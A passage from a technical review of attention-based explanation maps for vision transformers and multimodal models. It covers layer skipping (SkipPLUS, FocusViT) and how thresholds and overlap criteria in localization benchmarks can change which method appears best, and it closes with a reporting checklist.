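Dropping the first half of the layers improves the result for every model, though by less than one point for the larger LLaVA. The early layers do contain some signal, since they do better than chance everywhere. Keeping only the best 10% of layers helps more than dropping the first half, but choosing them requires about 100 images with marked evidence.

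*SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding maps from different layers of a vision transformer instead of multiplying them. Multiplication can make values vanish. A path with a weight of 0.1 in each of 12 layers contributes only 10⁻¹², and if a method sets some values to zero in every layer, almost the whole map can end up at zero. Mehri and colleagues saw this with one rollout-based method on a Base-size transformer, where the method did worse than random.

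Their procedure treats the part of the network from layer l onwards as a separate model. It computes a map for the tokens entering that part, repeats this for later starting layers, and adds up the maps. The PLUS version starts at the first layer. SkipPLUS starts in the middle, so it adds six maps for a 12-layer transformer. They chose the midpoint after leaving out layers one at a time and finding that the first and middle layers were the best places to start.

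Mehri and colleagues tested both versions on two ImageNet models and one model for bone X-rays. To remove a patch, they dropped its token instead of painting over the patch. The best results came from combining SkipPLUS with DecompX, a method from text models that tracks how much of each token's vector comes from each input token. This combination led on almost every measure, except insertion on the larger ImageNet model. Starting DecompX at the first layer gave noisy maps, and starting it later improved them.

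A map that skips the early layers and starts at layer 6 shows which tokens mattered from layer 6 onwards, and by then a token may contain information from other patches. The deletion test removes patches at the input, so the good results suggest that tokens halfway through these models still largely represent their own patches. That assumption is less safe for models with high-norm tokens.

*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) multiplies attention by its gradient, gives more weight to heads with larger gradients, and adds up the layers from a starting layer chosen to maximize a score such as insertion or deletion on validation images. On five sets of photographs, it had the highest faithfulness correlation. For example, compared with rollout, it scored 0.035 against 0.022 on flowers and 0.156 against 0.015 on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects.

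These correlations are all below 0.07 except on Caltech-101, and Ali and colleagues report no spreads. Nishankar and colleagues found averages in a similar range and could not use them to tell methods apart. Ali and colleagues also don't test their method without layer skipping or compare it with SkipPLUS, so the gain could come entirely from the gradients and head weights.

The paper's claim that its maps are sparser is also doubtful. It treats a low sparseness score as better, and its own maps score as low as 0.12 on flowers. With the usual Gini coefficient, a low score means a less concentrated map, so if the paper used that version, its maps were the least concentrated of those compared.

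Early attention can still be informative. In Walmer and colleagues' tests, the best heads already matched object outlines by layers 3 to 6. *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues, 2026) applied Kang and colleagues' head selection to hand-drawn sketches. The selected heads lay about 35% to 45% of the way through the network in LLaVA-1.5 and about 50% to 65% in DeepSeek-VL, another multimodal model. Always dropping the first half of the network would therefore discard the selected heads in LLaVA-1.5.

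Utintu and colleagues limited the search to the range typical of each model family. On sketches of scenes, the share of masks that had an overlap of at least 0.1 with the right object then rose by 0.03 to 0.09 across five models. They had found the ranges on the same sketches, so part of the gain may come from tuning to them.

They also tested whether a model uses the selected heads by zeroing the three selected most often in LLaVA-1.5-13B and asking it whether a named part was on the left or right of a sketch. The model's preference for the correct side, measured before softmax, fell from 0.854 to 0.736. Zeroing three other heads in the same layers lowered it by only 0.010. The selected heads therefore contributed to the answer, though accuracy hardly changed.

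### When the threshold decides the winner

Research on finding objects without training on outlines showed early on that thresholds need care. The usual approach was to train a classifier on class labels only, compute a map for the right class, and draw a box around the bright area. Reported accuracy on bird photographs rose from 49.4% with class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, to 62.3% with later methods.

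Choe, Oh and colleagues called these gains illusory in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020). Many papers had rescaled each map to a maximum of 1 and kept everything above a fixed threshold, usually 0.2. Others had tuned the threshold, in one case by looking at a few example images, and some had chosen settings using the test images. Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same annotated images and used each method's best threshold. None of five newer methods then showed a major improvement over CAM.

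A threshold of 0.2 after rescaling keeps every patch with at least a fifth of the highest value. In the 196-patch example without the bright patch, this keeps only the ten object patches. Adding the bright patch, at 0.20, raises the cut-off to 0.04, which removes the object patches because their value is 0.02. One stray patch can therefore make a method score much worse than others, even if its map otherwise separates the object well.

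In some images no threshold can give the right mask. Choe and colleagues give the example of a duck on water. If water is a better sign of a duck than the duck's feet are, a map that correctly measures this evidence makes the water brighter than the feet, so any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water.

"Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right" proposed a score called MaxBoxAcc that doesn't depend on a fixed threshold. It counts a box as correct if its intersection over union with the annotated box is at least 0.5, and reports the share of correct boxes at the best threshold. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but finding that threshold requires annotations, so the score is too optimistic for someone who has none. For datasets with exact outlines, the paper recommends measuring precision and recall at every threshold and reporting the area under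 the resulting curve.

MaxBoxAcc also depends on the overlap it requires. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) contrasts a reported MaxBoxAcc of 98.45% on the bird photographs with an overlap score of 73.12%. When the required overlap is 0.5, a box with an overlap of 0.499 fails just like one with 0.01. The longer version of Choe and colleagues' work, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), introduces an improved score that averages the results for required overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 instead of using only 0.5.

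An October 2026 study by Utintu and colleagues shows how much the required overlap can still matter. Their masks always contain the top 20% of patches, or 115 of the 576 in LLaVA-1.5. They compared these with masks of varying size from CLIPSeg and GroupViT, two models trained to segment images from text. The table gives the share of masks that reach each overlap.

| Sketches and model | At least 0.1 | At least 0.3 | At least 0.5 |
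|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts, CLIPSeg | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Object parts, GroupViT | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Object parts, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Scenes, CLIPSeg | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Scenes, GroupViT | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Scenes, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

LLaVA's attention is clearly ahead at an overlap threshold of 0.1. At 0.5, it ranks last on object parts and second on scenes, but none of the differences at that threshold are statistically significant.

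The fixed size of the mask explains part of the change. If a mask covers 20% of the image, its overlap with a target that covers 5% can't exceed 0.25, even if it contains the whole target. The overlap can reach 0.5 only if the target covers between 10% and 40% of the image, but it can reach 0.1 if the target covers at least 2%. A loose criterion therefore favours a large fixed mask. If a target covers a sixth of the image, even a mask made of randomly chosen patches has an overlap of about 0.1.

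Utintu and colleagues attribute the weak result at 0.5 to masks that cover too little. On object parts, the mask was about 1.5 times as large as the part but covered only 54% of it, and 65% of the mask lay outside the part. Larger masks improved the result at 0.5, but these figures suggest many masks were also in the wrong place.

CLIPSeg's threshold may have been just as important. Its highest point lay inside the right part in 56% of cases, compared with 46% for LLaVA, but only 27% of CLIPSeg's masks reached an overlap of 0.1, the loosest test. So in at least 29% of cases, CLIPSeg's highest point was in the right part but its mask failed that test. Utintu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for CLIPSeg and tried other thresholds only for LLaVA, so a different threshold for CLIPSeg might have changed the ranking.

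### What to report with a thresholded map

Someone who wants to check a thresholded map needs to be able to repeat every step from the model's numbers to the mask. A report should state:

- the model, the layers and heads, and the token whose attention the map shows
- how the values were rescaled, and whether this was done for each image, layer or head
- the order of the steps, since cutting each head and then adding gives a different map from adding and then cutting
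- the threshold rule with its value, and which numbers went into any mean or standard deviation
- whether the mask keeps the original values or replaces them with ones, and how the test orders tied patches
- the settings for smoothing, grouping, minimum region size and any neighbourhood filter
- which images were used to choose these settings, and whether the same images appear in the results

Omitting even a small detail on this list can prevent others from reproducing a map. Ayyar and colleagues' formulas take the mean, standard deviation and maximum over a head's whole table, although the map shows only the class token's row, and using that row alone would give a different cutoff. Utintu and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues' method for selecting heads but give a formula that computes entropy from the weights of single patches. Kang and colleagues computed it from the areas of connected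 regions, so the two formulas can select different heads.

A comparison should report scores for the unfiltered map and for a range of thresholds, so that readers can see whether one method scores higher throughout or only at the published threshold. It should also put a random map through the same filter, because smoothing and grouping can make random numbers look like a few plausible regions. Publishing the soft map, before thresholding, lets readers apply a different threshold, and a 14 by 14 grid has only 196 numbers per image.
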